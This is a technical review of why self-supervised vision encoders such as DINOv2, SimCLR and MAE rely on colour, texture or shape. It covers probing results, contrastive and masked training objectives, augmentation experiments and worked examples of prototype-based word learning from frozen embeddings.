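These results don't measure a preference between colour and shape, because the prototype test never sets one against the other. A model could fail the test because colour is a small part of the embedding or because cosine similarity gives colour little weight. But if colour is weak in the child's-eye encoder, it is unlikely to be what overrides shape there.

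### Does an encoder know that bananas are yellow?

An encoder may represent an object's typical colour even when the picture doesn't show it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected images of 708 kinds of object with one typical (canonical) colour, such as bananas. They converted the images to greyscale, evened out the brightness and trained linear probes to predict the typical colour, out of ten options, from a frozen encoder's output. Always guessing the most common colour would be right 14% of the time.

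The probes were trained on some kinds of object and tested on others. A probe predicting the colour of a grey banana had never been trained on bananas, so it had to rely on something that grey bananas share with other yellow things.

| Encoder | Typical colour from grey images | Loss compared with colour images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 32.8 points |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 39.5 points |
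| CLIP | 41.5% | 34.9 points |
| MAE | 40.3% | 35.3 points |

These are the results at each encoder's best layer. The differences between encoders are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that DINOv2 captures more colour information than the others. It does show that encoders can learn about colour without captions, because DINOv2 and MAE trained on images alone. Within the DINOv2 family, scores rose with model size, from 41.8% for the smallest to 48.0% for the largest.

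The greyscale conversion might have left some trace of the original colour, for instance in brightness. Chen and colleagues checked this with pairs of images showing the same object in its normal colour and in a false one, such as a blue strawberry. After conversion to grey, a probe could not recover the false colour, but it could recover the object's typical colour about as well from the recoloured image as from the original.

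A second probe predicted which object was in the picture, to test whether the colour answer followed from recognising the object. In the later layers of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, the colour probe gave the predicted object's typical colour 55 to 65% of the time, whether or not the prediction was right. It did so less often for MAE. Recognising an object and answering with its typical colour are therefore only loosely linked.

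This doesn't quite show that the encoder knows bananas are yellow. A probe could do much better than chance by learning that furry animals are often brown, because the encoder represents fur. Chen and colleagues accept that cues like texture and material survive the conversion. They claim that typical colour can be read from the representation of the object, which is weaker than claiming that the encoder stores a fact about bananas. Most of a probe's success on ordinary photographs comes from visible colour, since accuracy fell by 33 to 40 points when it was removed.

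The result complicates tests that remove colour from photographs. The networks in Burgert and colleagues' suppression test lost little accuracy in greyscale, so they rarely need visible colour to name an object. But the embedding of a grey photograph may still carry some colour information that comes with recognising the object.

Chen and colleagues also looked at encoders that had trained further as part of a vision-language model. In Molmo, a model built on CLIP, object identity became much harder to read from the encoder (from 65.0% to 26.2%) and typical colour somewhat harder (from 43.9% to 36.8%), but both became readable again inside the language model. The encoder in PaliGemma, which is built on SigLIP, hardly changed. When asked for the colour of the object in a grey image, where the right answer was "gray", the complete Molmo model was right 23.4% of the time and PaliGemma 17.3%.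 When asked for the object's usual colour, PaliGemma was right 4.1% of the time, although a probe could read it from the model's internal states 43.2% of the time. A system's wrong answer about colour is therefore poor evidence about what its encoder contains.

### Which encoders prefer colour to shape?

No paper seems to report Ritter's test, a direct choice between a shape match and a colour match, for DINOv2, DINOv3 or any other self-supervised encoder. *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* by Lee, Lee and Kim has the closest benchmark. Each trial has a picture of an object, a picture of something related to it in meaning and a picture of an unrelated lure. For a banana, the related picture might be an apple and the lure a school bus, which is also yellow. Other lures match the object in shape. The encoder passes if the related picture has a higher cosine similarity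 to the object than the lure does, so a lower pass rate means that the lures mislead the encoder more often.

The benchmark has two sets. POPORO has 400 triplets that psychologists made for people, and PoporoIN has 1,000 triplets of ImageNet photographs. The table shows the pass rates for the seven self-supervised encoders. VICReg and SwAV are also methods of training without labels.

| Encoder | POPORO, colour lure | POPORO, shape lure | PoporoIN, colour lure | PoporoIN, shape lure |
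| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VICReg ResNet-50 | 50.6% | 38.7% | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 41.7% | 52.6% | 50.4% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 41.3% | 57.2% | 50.4% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 54.7% | 47.4% | 70.8% | 60.0% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 62.4% | 52.6% | 73.0% | 59.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 80.0% | 61.7% | 68.6% | 58.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 60.8% |

Shape lures fooled every encoder more often than colour lures did on both sets, 14 comparisons in all. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, such as the two-point gap for the larger DINOv2 on POPORO.

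This suggests that shape influences these embeddings more than colour does, although the comparison is indirect. Colour lures and shape lures appear in different triplets with different related pictures, so one group may be harder. The lures also don't isolate a single cue. One of Lee and colleagues' examples of a shape lure pairs a basketball with an orange, which match in colour too.

The evidence for greater reliance on colour comes from small networks. In *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, Zhuang (2023) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny photographs) with MoCo v2, SimCLR v2 and SimSiam, a similar method that doesn't push different images apart, and compared the hues of each image with those of its four nearest neighbours in the embedding. The neighbours were closer in colour for the contrastive encoders, with an average hue difference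 of 27.0 to 28.9, against 33.2 for a supervised encoder. The contrastive encoders were also worse at recognising silhouettes, at 47 to 57% against 61%.

Zhuang measured hue on only 265 images, chosen because all three contrastive encoders had made the same mistake on them while the supervised network was right. Many of the mistakes looked like colour confusions, such as taking a brown plane for a horse. This selection would make the contrastive encoders look more dependent on colour than they generally are. Converting the whole test set to grey lowered their accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points and the supervised network's by 5.4.

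*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) also suggests that DINO relies on colour. It compares DINO with CLIP using pairs of images that one encoder rated very similar (above 0.8) and the other did not (below 0.5). The pairs that only DINO rated similar tended to share a colour scheme, whereas CLIP grouped images by the type of object or by the text in them. By design, these are the cases where the two encoders disagree most, and images that share a colour scheme may also share a layout or texture. The comparison supports the view that DINO gives colour more weight than CLIP does, but DINO could still give more weight to shape than to colour.

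## Why would training without labels favour colour and local features?

Self-supervised encoders can often do their training tasks using colour, texture or small parts, without representing an object's outline. In contrastive training, for example, the encoder has to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Two crops of a photograph usually share their colours and much of their texture, but may show different parts of the object. How much an encoder relies on these cues depends heavily on how its developers alter the copies.

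### A task that colour can solve

For each altered copy in a batch, SimCLR's encoder has to pick out the other copy of the same image, its partner, from all the copies. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the encoder does this badly. For a copy *i* with partner *j*,

loss = −log( exp(sim(*i*, *j*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*i*, *k*)/τ) )

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over every candidate *k*, including the partner. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how much more weight the loss gives to similar candidates than to dissimilar ones.

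Suppose an encoder represents only colour. Two crops of one photo have nearly the same mix of colours, so let their similarity be 1. Let the first crop's similarity to each of 255 copies of other images be 0, and let τ be 0.1. The numerator is exp(10), about 22,026. Each of the other candidates adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, which is therefore about 22,281. The fraction is about 0.989 and the loss is about 0.012. An encoder that treated all 256 candidates alike would have a loss of log 256, about 5.5.

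Learning anything more, including the object's shape, could therefore lower this encoder's loss by at most 0.012. The training signal has also almost vanished. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula in which the pull on the partner's embedding is proportional to 1 minus the fraction. That is 0.996 for the guessing encoder and 0.011 for the one that has learned colour, so the pull is about 87 times weaker.

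Colours separate images less cleanly in real batches. If five of the other images had exactly the same colours as the reference, the loss would rise to about 1.8, and the encoder could lower it only by learning something besides colour.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) identified this shortcut in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR. A colour histogram, which counts how much of each colour an image contains, is enough to tell images apart, so they changed the colours of each copy at random. In the worked example, suppose that this reduces the partner's colour similarity from 1 to 0.3 while the others stay at 0. The loss goes back up to about 2.6, and learning other properties can again lower it considerably.

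Colour distortion leaves texture mostly intact, however. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its hindquarters still share fur texture after a change of hue, and neither shows the dog's outline. SimCLR also blurs some copies, which removes fine detail but not coarse texture. An encoder could match the two crops by their fur, or by learning that such heads and hindquarters belong to the same kind of animal. Both solutions lower the loss, and the formula alone doesn't determine which one the encoder will find.

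### One cue suppressing another

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, rewrote the loss as two terms. One falls as the embeddings of the two copies of an image become more similar, and the other falls as the embeddings of all the images spread out. Neither term refers to what is in the picture, so any property that the copies share and that varies between images can lower the loss.

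To test what happens when several properties qualify, they added extra channels of random bits to the red, green and blue channels of images. Both copies of an image carried the same bits, which the augmentations did not change. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning anything useful about the image itself. Changing the batch size, using other versions of the contrastive loss and adding a memory of earlier images, as in MoCo, did not help. Each extra bit doubles the number of images the bits can tell apart, so the batch would also have to double to make the bits insufficient, and it would soon have to be larger than the whole dataset.

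The same bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, probably because it cannot reconstruct the picture from the bits. In a preliminary test, the bits also harmed BYOL, even though BYOL trains a student network to match a teacher and has no term that pushes different images apart.

Random bits are artificial, so Chen, Luo and Li also placed two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept the first digit at 20 × 20 pixels and made the second larger. After training, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the small digit from its embedding when that digit appeared alone.

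| Accuracy on the small digit, by size of the other digit | 20 px | 40 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

When the neighbouring digit was large and the temperature was higher, SimCLR represented the small digit hardly better than an untrained network did. A network trained on labels, with the same augmentations and architecture, lost no accuracy on it. For another set of images, the researchers overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs. As they used more distinct digits, SimCLR's embedding became better at distinguishing digits and worse at distinguishing the objects in the photographs, while a supervised network's accuracy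 on the objects barely changed. They acknowledge that these images are not realistic. A texture that covers the whole frame resembles the large digit in that it takes up more of the picture than the outline does.

Robinson and colleagues say that an encoder suppresses a property, such as shape, if its embeddings follow the same distribution whatever value the property takes. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions (unlimited comparison images, and properties that vary independently and uniformly), an encoder that suppresses a property and one that fully distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. Training for longer or on larger batches therefore does not guarantee that shape enters the embedding.

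They then trained 33 SimCLR encoders, with different settings, on Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images of shapes, textures and colours. Encoders that did better at the training task, as measured by a lower loss, made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

Lowering the temperature (τ) made shape and texture easier to read from the encoder and colour harder, and raising it did the reverse. This is probably because, in the formula, the push away from each of the other images is proportional to its share of the sum. In the worked batch with five images of the same colour as the reference, those five receive 99.8% of the push at τ = 0.1 and 13% at τ = 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images that colour can't separate from the reference. Robinson and colleagues got a similar result by choosing comparison images that were hard to tell from the reference.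 But the gain in one property came at the expense of another, and texture remained easier to read than shape at every setting.

These losses apply to the output of a few extra layers, the projection head, which developers remove before using the encoder. Chen, Luo and Li note that the embedding below the head is a much better representation than the head's output. That embedding may therefore keep some shape information that the loss does not reward, but digits were still suppressed in their tests, so the head does not always prevent features from being lost.

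### Cropping, blur and noise

Random crops may favour texture for another reason, which also applies to networks trained with labels. The usual recipe takes a crop covering 8 to 100% of the image and stretches it to a standard size. The crop often cuts off the outline of a large object but leaves its texture visible. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training four supervised networks with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre.

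| Shape bias, cue-conflict test | Random crops | Centre crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Centre crops raised the shape bias of every network. They also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50, so developers who select for accuracy will tend to choose crops that favour texture.

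The researchers also trained ResNet-50 with changes to the image's appearance, applying each change to half of the training images.

| Change to the training images | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Quarter turns | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Blanked-out square | 21.4% | 20.3% |
| Edge filter | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 33.3% |
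| Random pixel noise | 30.7% | 42.2% |

The often-quoted rise from 25.2% to 33.3% with colour distortion, and to 42.2% with noise, thus applies only to centre crops. With random crops, which self-supervised methods use, the score was 25.8% with colour distortion and 30.7% with noise. The centre-crop networks in this table also trained without random mirror flips, and their baseline is about three points below the centre-crop ResNet-50 in the previous table, so differences of that size between recipes may mean little.

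Noise and colour distortion made the networks' predictions match the shape more often and the texture less often. With random crops, noise raised shape matches from 11.7% to 17.2% of all images and lowered texture matches from 48.4% to 38.8%. The effect of colour distortion is harder to interpret, because colour is part of the texture cue in the conflict images. A network's predictions may match the texture less often only because it has learned to ignore colour.

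The effects add up. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%. Applying the changes to three quarters of the images instead of half raised it to 55.2%, and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Over the same sequence, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

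SimCLR uses random crops, which favoured texture in these experiments, along with colour distortion and blur, which favoured shape. It does not use noise. This mix fits its score, which was above an ordinary supervised network's but well below 50%. In contrastive training, however, the crops also define the task, so their effect could be larger or smaller than these supervised results suggest.

### Matching small crops to large ones

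The self-distillation loss in DINO compares a student network's output for one crop with a teacher's output for another. Each network turns its output into a list of proportions that add up to 1, as if it were sorting images into categories, although nobody has defined the categories. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two lists:

loss = −Σ P(teacher, *c*) × log P(student, *c*)

with the sum over the categories *c*. If the teacher's list is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's is the same, the loss is 0.80. If the student's list is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the loss is 1.97. To keep the networks from giving every image the same answer, the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's output before making the list.

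The usual recipe takes two large crops, each covering 32 to 100% of the image, and eight small ones, each covering 5 to 32%. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all ten. This gives two comparisons between large crops and sixteen between a small crop and a large one, excluding comparisons of a crop with itself.

Matching a small crop to a large one could favour either local features or overall shape. A patch of fur can produce the same list as the whole dog if both networks sort images by fur, or if the student learns to infer the whole dog from the fur, which would require some representation of the animal. Doshi, Fel and colleagues favour the second explanation, crediting DINOv2's score on the anagram pictures mainly to this matching.

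In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) removed parts of the recipe one at a time. All their encoders were ViT-L/16 transformers trained on ImageNet. They measured classification by finding the ten training images nearest to each test image. They also measured semantic correspondence by marking a point on one object, such as the tip of an ear, and checking how often the most similar patch in a picture of another object of the same kind was close to the matching point.

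| Training | Crops | Classification | Semantic correspondence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-distillation and masked patches (DINOv2) | 2 large, 8 small | 80.4% | 42.5% |
| Self-distillation only | 2 large, 8 small | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| Self-distillation only | 4 large | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| Self-distillation only | 2 large | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| Self-distillation only | 1 large, 8 small | 47.0% | 10.6% |
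| Self-distillation, one crop with four colour or lighting changes | 4 copies of 1 crop | 22.4% | 20.1% |
| Self-distillation, crops from two photos of the same class | 4 large | 31.0% | 7.3% |
| Masked patches only | 2 large | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Removing the small crops lowered classification accuracy by nearly seven points but correspondence by less than one. Removing the second large crop lowered both far more. The useful signal came mostly from matching two large crops that show the same object in different positions. An ear, for example, appears in a different place in each crop, and the encoder has to produce similar output despite the shift. These results weaken the idea that DINOv2 learned how parts fit together from small crops. They don't refute it, because correspondence compares patches, while the anagram test uses the summary of the whole image.

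The best size for the large crops depended on the task. When both crops covered the same fixed share of the image, classification was best at 40%, semantic correspondence at 60%, and matching points on different views of one physical object at 72%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a similar conflict in supervised networks, where larger crops increased shape bias but lowered ImageNet accuracy. In both cases, tuning the crops for ImageNet accuracy makes them smaller than is best for other abilities.

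Sunagad and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and an encoder could match one ear to another by local contour or fur. They also kept the colour and blur changes fixed. They used only ImageNet and did not study DINOv3, so the relative importance of the components may differ at larger scale.

### Filling in hidden patches

In masked-image modelling, the loss applies to each hidden patch separately. For an encoder that predicts pixels, such as MAE, it is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values over the hidden patches:

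loss = average of (predicted pixel − true pixel)²

The surrounding patches often provide enough information to fill in a masked patch well. A gap in a brick wall is easy to fill from the bricks around it, and the outline of the house adds little. Colour information is also useful for this task, as Igali and Shamoi suggested for MAE, whereas contrastive training changes colours at random, which makes them unreliable. A patch that covers the edge of an object is harder to fill in, because the encoder has to work out how the outline continues.

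DINOv2's student has to match the teacher's features at the hidden positions, so it does not have to reproduce exact colours. Sunagad and colleagues found that this loss added 10.5 points of correspondence when they combined it with self-distillation, but failed almost completely on its own. A teacher that has learned nothing gives the student nothing useful to predict. MAE doesn't have this problem because its target is the image's own pixels, which are informative from the start.

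Park and colleagues compared the attention patterns of two ViT-B/16 networks, one trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and the other with SimMIM, which predicts masked patches. In the later layers, each patch in the contrastive network attended to patches much farther away. The network's attention often followed the object's boundary and was nearly identical for every patch. In the masked network, attention stayed near each patch and varied from one patch to the next. DINO showed a pattern like MoCo v3's, and MAE and BEiT showed patterns like SimMIM's.

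They attribute the difference to the losses, since the contrastive loss compares summaries of whole images and the masked loss compares individual patches. Their behavioural tests are consistent with this. On photographs with altered textures, a linear probe on the contrastive network classified by shape more often than a supervised network or a probe on the masked network. Fine-grained noise reduced the masked network's accuracy more than the contrastive network's.

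However, the two networks differ in augmentation as well as loss. Contrastive methods train with strong colour changes and blur, whereas masked methods usually need little beyond cropping. Blurring the copies of an image makes fine detail less reliable for matching them, which could push an encoder towards broad structure whatever the loss. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's results suggest that such an effect could be large.

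So contrastive training need not lead to local features, at least in a transformer, where every patch can draw on the whole image. But the near-identical attention patterns make the patches of one image hard to tell apart, so such an encoder might represent the object's outline well and the differences between its parts poorly.

### Easy cues and reliable cues

A more general explanation, which would cover all these methods as well as supervised training, is that which cue a network uses depends on how well the cue predicts the right answer and how easy it is to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately.

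They built artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature *c* and a shortcut feature *s*. Each input was a list of 100 values:

input = α(*s*) × *s* × *w*(*s*) + α(*c*) × *c* × *w*(*c*)

where *w*(*s*) and *w*(*c*) are random directions and the two α values set how strongly each feature appears. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut gave it no more often than that, and in most conditions less often, but appeared more strongly. For each trained network, the researchers compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent because the two features are correlated.

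When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear steps between their layers showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers also proved, for very wide two-layer networks and with some approximations, that the bias is absent when the networks are linear and present when they use ReLU, a common nonlinear unit.

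They then made the same comparison with pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape was a clue to the label, and the shape's size determined how available that clue was. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue. Texture and background usually cover more pixels than an outline, so they would be more available in this sense.

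All of these networks learned from labels. In contrastive training, the network has to identify which candidate is the partner instead of predicting a label. Colour is highly predictive of the partner and easy to extract, which would explain why it suppresses shape unless developers distort the colours. Extending the results from labelled to contrastive training is an inference, but it agrees with Robinson and colleagues, who found that easy training tasks favoured colour, which an untrained encoder already represents well.

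In practice, predictivity and availability are harder to separate than in the artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability to a network rose as the shortcut was made more predictive of the true label. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first. An explanation based on availability therefore needs some evidence of availability from outside the trained network. Otherwise, saying that the network prefers the easier cue is nearly circular.

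### Is the architecture responsible?

Ali Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks, and that more data or better augmentation won't remove it. Kayyam makes this argument in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in the accompanying slides, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026).

The case study uses simple images, 28 pixels on a side. Every square contains a grating and every circle contains dots, so a network can learn the task perfectly from shape or texture alone. The objects vary in size and position. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 labelled images without augmentation: a CNN, a ViT, a multilayer perceptron (which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours) and a sparse CNN (which keeps only its strongest responses). Each result is the average of ten runs.

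All four networks were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, their accuracy at naming the shape collapsed because they followed the texture. They also did better on texture alone than on shape alone. The sparse CNN relied on shape more than the others did, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

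These results show that small networks can prefer texture when nothing in the data requires it. They give much less support to the claim that convolution is the cause, because the perceptron and the ViT, which have no convolutional layers of the usual kind, also did better on texture than on shape. Texture may have been easier to extract from these images, since a square and a circle of varying size differ mainly at a few corner pixels in such small pictures. In the texture-only test, the texture also filled the whole frame, so the networks had more of it to use than during training.

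Other experiments hold the architecture fixed and change the training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a smaller letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to do so. They also raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without changing its design. Burgert and colleagues found that, when they scrambled local shape, a ResNet-50 kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy with a modern training recipe as without it. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the preference for texture returns when the images change. The case study used no augmentation, so it did not test this.

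Architecture has some influence. BagNet-17 learned texture more easily than shape, as one would expect of a network that can't relate distant parts of an image. In a supervised ResNet-50, a linear probe could identify the shape class of conflict images 66.2% of the time before the final pooling step, which averages over positions, and less often after it. This gives some support to Kayyam's point that pooling discards spatial relationships. The abstract of the published paper, *Position*, also describes these relationships as essential to genuine shape understanding. But Kim and colleagues found higher shape sensitivity in Swin, which limits attention to windows, and in CMT, which adds convolution, than in a plain ViT, so more global attention does not always mean more use of shape.

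### Causes that researchers have isolated

Researchers have tested most of the proposed causes by changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed, which gives the best evidence about a cause. But only some of these experiments measured a preference between shape and texture.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed on its own | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | SimCLR or labels, with the same ResNet-50 and augmentations | Shape bias |
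| Objective | SimCLR or labels, on images with competing digits | Whether a probe could read the weaker cue |
| Cropping | Random or centre crops, in supervised networks | Shape bias |
| Colour, blur and noise | One change at a time, in supervised ResNet-50s | Shape bias |
| Small crops | Present or absent in DINO training | Classification and correspondence |
| Masked patches | Present or absent in DINOv2 training | Classification and correspondence |
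| Architecture | Convolution or local attention, with labels | Shape bias |
| Training images | Head-camera video or ImageNet, both with DINO | Colour, size and texture tested separately |

Augmentation is the best-supported explanation. In a ResNet-50 trained with labels, a combination of crops, colour changes, blur and noise changed shape bias by more than 35 points. Replacing the labels with SimCLR's objective, while keeping augmentation the same, changed it by about three points, as did replacing convolution with local attention.

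The small effect of the objective seems to conflict with the digit experiments, where SimCLR lost the small digit and the supervised network kept it. One difference is that the colour changes and blur in Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's comparison weakened the easiest cues for both networks. In the digit experiments, the large digit survived every augmentation, so only training on labels pushed a network to learn the small one. The objective may therefore matter mainly when the augmentations leave an easy cue intact. Texture could be such a cue in contrastive training, since cropping and colour distortion change it little.

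Labels are unlikely to explain texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith considered whether telling ImageNet's many dog breeds apart forces a network to learn texture. If labels were the whole cause, training without them should have removed the bias, but all the self-supervised networks in their study still chose texture more often than shape. However, the networks' final classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, which may have restored some of the bias.

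The augmentation results come from supervised networks, and the crop experiments on DINO did not test shape against texture, so it is unknown whether larger crops or added noise would shift a self-supervised encoder by as much. Comparing published encoders can't answer this, because their training recipes differ in many small ways that also affect shape bias. In Hermann and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50s, for instance, raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, increased shape bias.

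## What can a word learner acquire from a frozen encoder?

A word is easy to learn from a frozen encoder when it applies to images that the encoder already places close together. The encoder fixes these distances before word learning begins, so a learner that compares whole embeddings inherits the encoder's biases, as with the invented mugs and bowls. A learner that trains its own weights can override those biases, but only if its examples show which property to ignore.

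### A worked example with shape and colour

This invented example does not describe a real encoder. Each embedding has a shape part of length 1 and a colour part of length 2, so its total length is √(1² + 2²) = √5. Each shape has its own direction within the shape part, at right angles to every other shape's direction, and colours work the same way within the colour part.

Suppose a frozen encoder gives each colour and each shape its own dimension, with a value of 2 for an object's colour and 1 for its shape. A prototype learner gets one example of the word "dax", a red cup. A red bowl matches it only in colour, so the dot product of their embeddings is 2 × 2 = 4. Each embedding has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. A blue cup matches the red cup only in shape, which gives a dot product of 1 × 1 = 1 and a similarity of 0.2. The learner therefore extends "dax" to the red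 bowl rather than the blue cup, even though shape can be decoded perfectly from the embeddings.

Suppose instead that the learner gets *k* cups in *k* different colours. The prototype, which is their average embedding, keeps its full shape part because every example is a cup, but each colour now contributes only 2/*k*. The product with the prototype is still 1 for a cup in a new colour, and it is 2 × 2/*k* = 4/*k* for a bowl in one of the old colours. The two objects' embeddings have the same length, so the one with the larger product is closer to the prototype. That is the cup once *k* exceeds 4.

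| Examples of "dax" | Similarity of a cup in a new colour | Similarity of a bowl in an old colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 red cup | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 cups, 2 colours | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 4 cups, 4 colours | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 5 cups, 5 colours | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 cups, 10 colours | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 10 red cups | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that more examples don't help if they all share a colour. The average of ten red cups is the same as one red cup, so shape never outweighs colour. The result depends on how common the most common colour is. If that colour is white and a fraction *p* of the cups are white, the product for a white bowl is 4*p*, so shape outweighs colour only when *p* is below a quarter. If half the cups in a household were white, this learner would keep preferring a white bowl to a green cup however many cups it saw.

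The threshold grows with the square of the imbalance. Shape would need more than nine colours if the colour part had length 3, but two would be enough if the parts were equal in length. The same calculation applies if texture is the stronger part.

### What a trained classifier can correct

A prototype learner can misname objects even when its examples are varied. Suppose that 70% of cups are red and 30% are blue, that 30% of bowls are red and 70% are blue, and that the learner has thousands of examples of each. The cup prototype has a red component of 1.4 and a blue one of 0.6, and the bowl prototype has the reverse. For a blue cup, the product with the cup prototype is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and with the bowl prototype it is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, so the learner calls it a bowl. It misnames the 30% of cups that are blue and the 30% of bowls that are red, and more examples will not change that.

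A linear classifier, such as a linear probe, can learn to give colour no weight and name every cup and bowl correctly if the examples include some blue cups and red bowls. A prototype learner can't, because it stores only the average of each category, not how the members vary around it.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for this kind of failure. They treated each category as a cloud of points in the embedding space and worked out how often a prototype learner goes wrong when it chooses between categories *a* and *b* after *m* examples of each. The error on images of *a* is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

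SNR = ½ × (*S* + *B*/*m*) / √(1/(*D* × *m*) + *O*(*b*)/*m* + *O*(*a*))

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 1 means an error of about 16%, and a ratio of 2 about 2%. The terms are:

- *S*, the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the spread of cloud *a*
- *B*, a comparison of the two spreads, which is negative if *a* is the more varied category, so that with few examples a varied category loses images to a compact one
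- *D*, roughly the number of directions in which the members of *a* vary
- *O*(*a*) and *O*(*b*), how much each category varies along the line that joins the two centres

In the example of the cups and bowls, *O*(*a*) arises because the two prototypes differ partly in colour and individual cups also vary in colour. As the number of examples grows, every term except *S* and *O*(*a*) shrinks towards zero. A later version of the formula, in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, adds another overlap term, but *O*(*a*) is still the only source of noise that more examples can't reduce.

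The formula closely predicted errors on real photographs. Sorscher and colleagues tested a prototype learner on embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. The learner had to distinguish pairs of categories drawn from 1,000 that were absent from the network's training. It was right 92.0% of the time after one example of each category and 98.6% after five, compared with 50% for guessing. With five examples, accuracy was only 56% on embeddings from an untrained ResNet-50 and 66% on raw pixels. A SimCLR encoder, which is trained without labels, also supported accurate learning from a few examples, so labels were not essential.

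They then compared the prototype learner with a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples and so takes some account of how a category varies. The two did equally well with up to about eight examples, and the max-margin classifier did better with more. A trained classifier can correct an encoder's biases, but it needs enough examples to learn which properties vary within a category.

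Even a trained classifier tends to rely on the more strongly represented property when its training examples fit either property equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report an easy and a hard property of strings of ones and zeros. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in their embeddings. (In the worked example, with equal numbers of shapes and colours, colour would account for 80%.) The researchers then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on those embeddings to predict a label that the two properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, both kinds of classifier relied mainly on the easy one.

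How strongly a network represents a property doesn't depend only on how easy the property is to learn. In the same study, plain CNNs and ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, were trained to classify the colour, shape and texture of a single object. Colour was the easiest property for both to learn, but only the plain CNNs represented it most strongly, while the ResNets represented shape most strongly. With three objects in the image, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. All these networks learned from labels, so the results don't show which property a self-supervised encoder will represent most strongly.

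Compressing an embedding before learning from it can also remove the weaker property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variation in one network, the easy property could still be read out perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The hard property became readable again only when they kept at least four directions.

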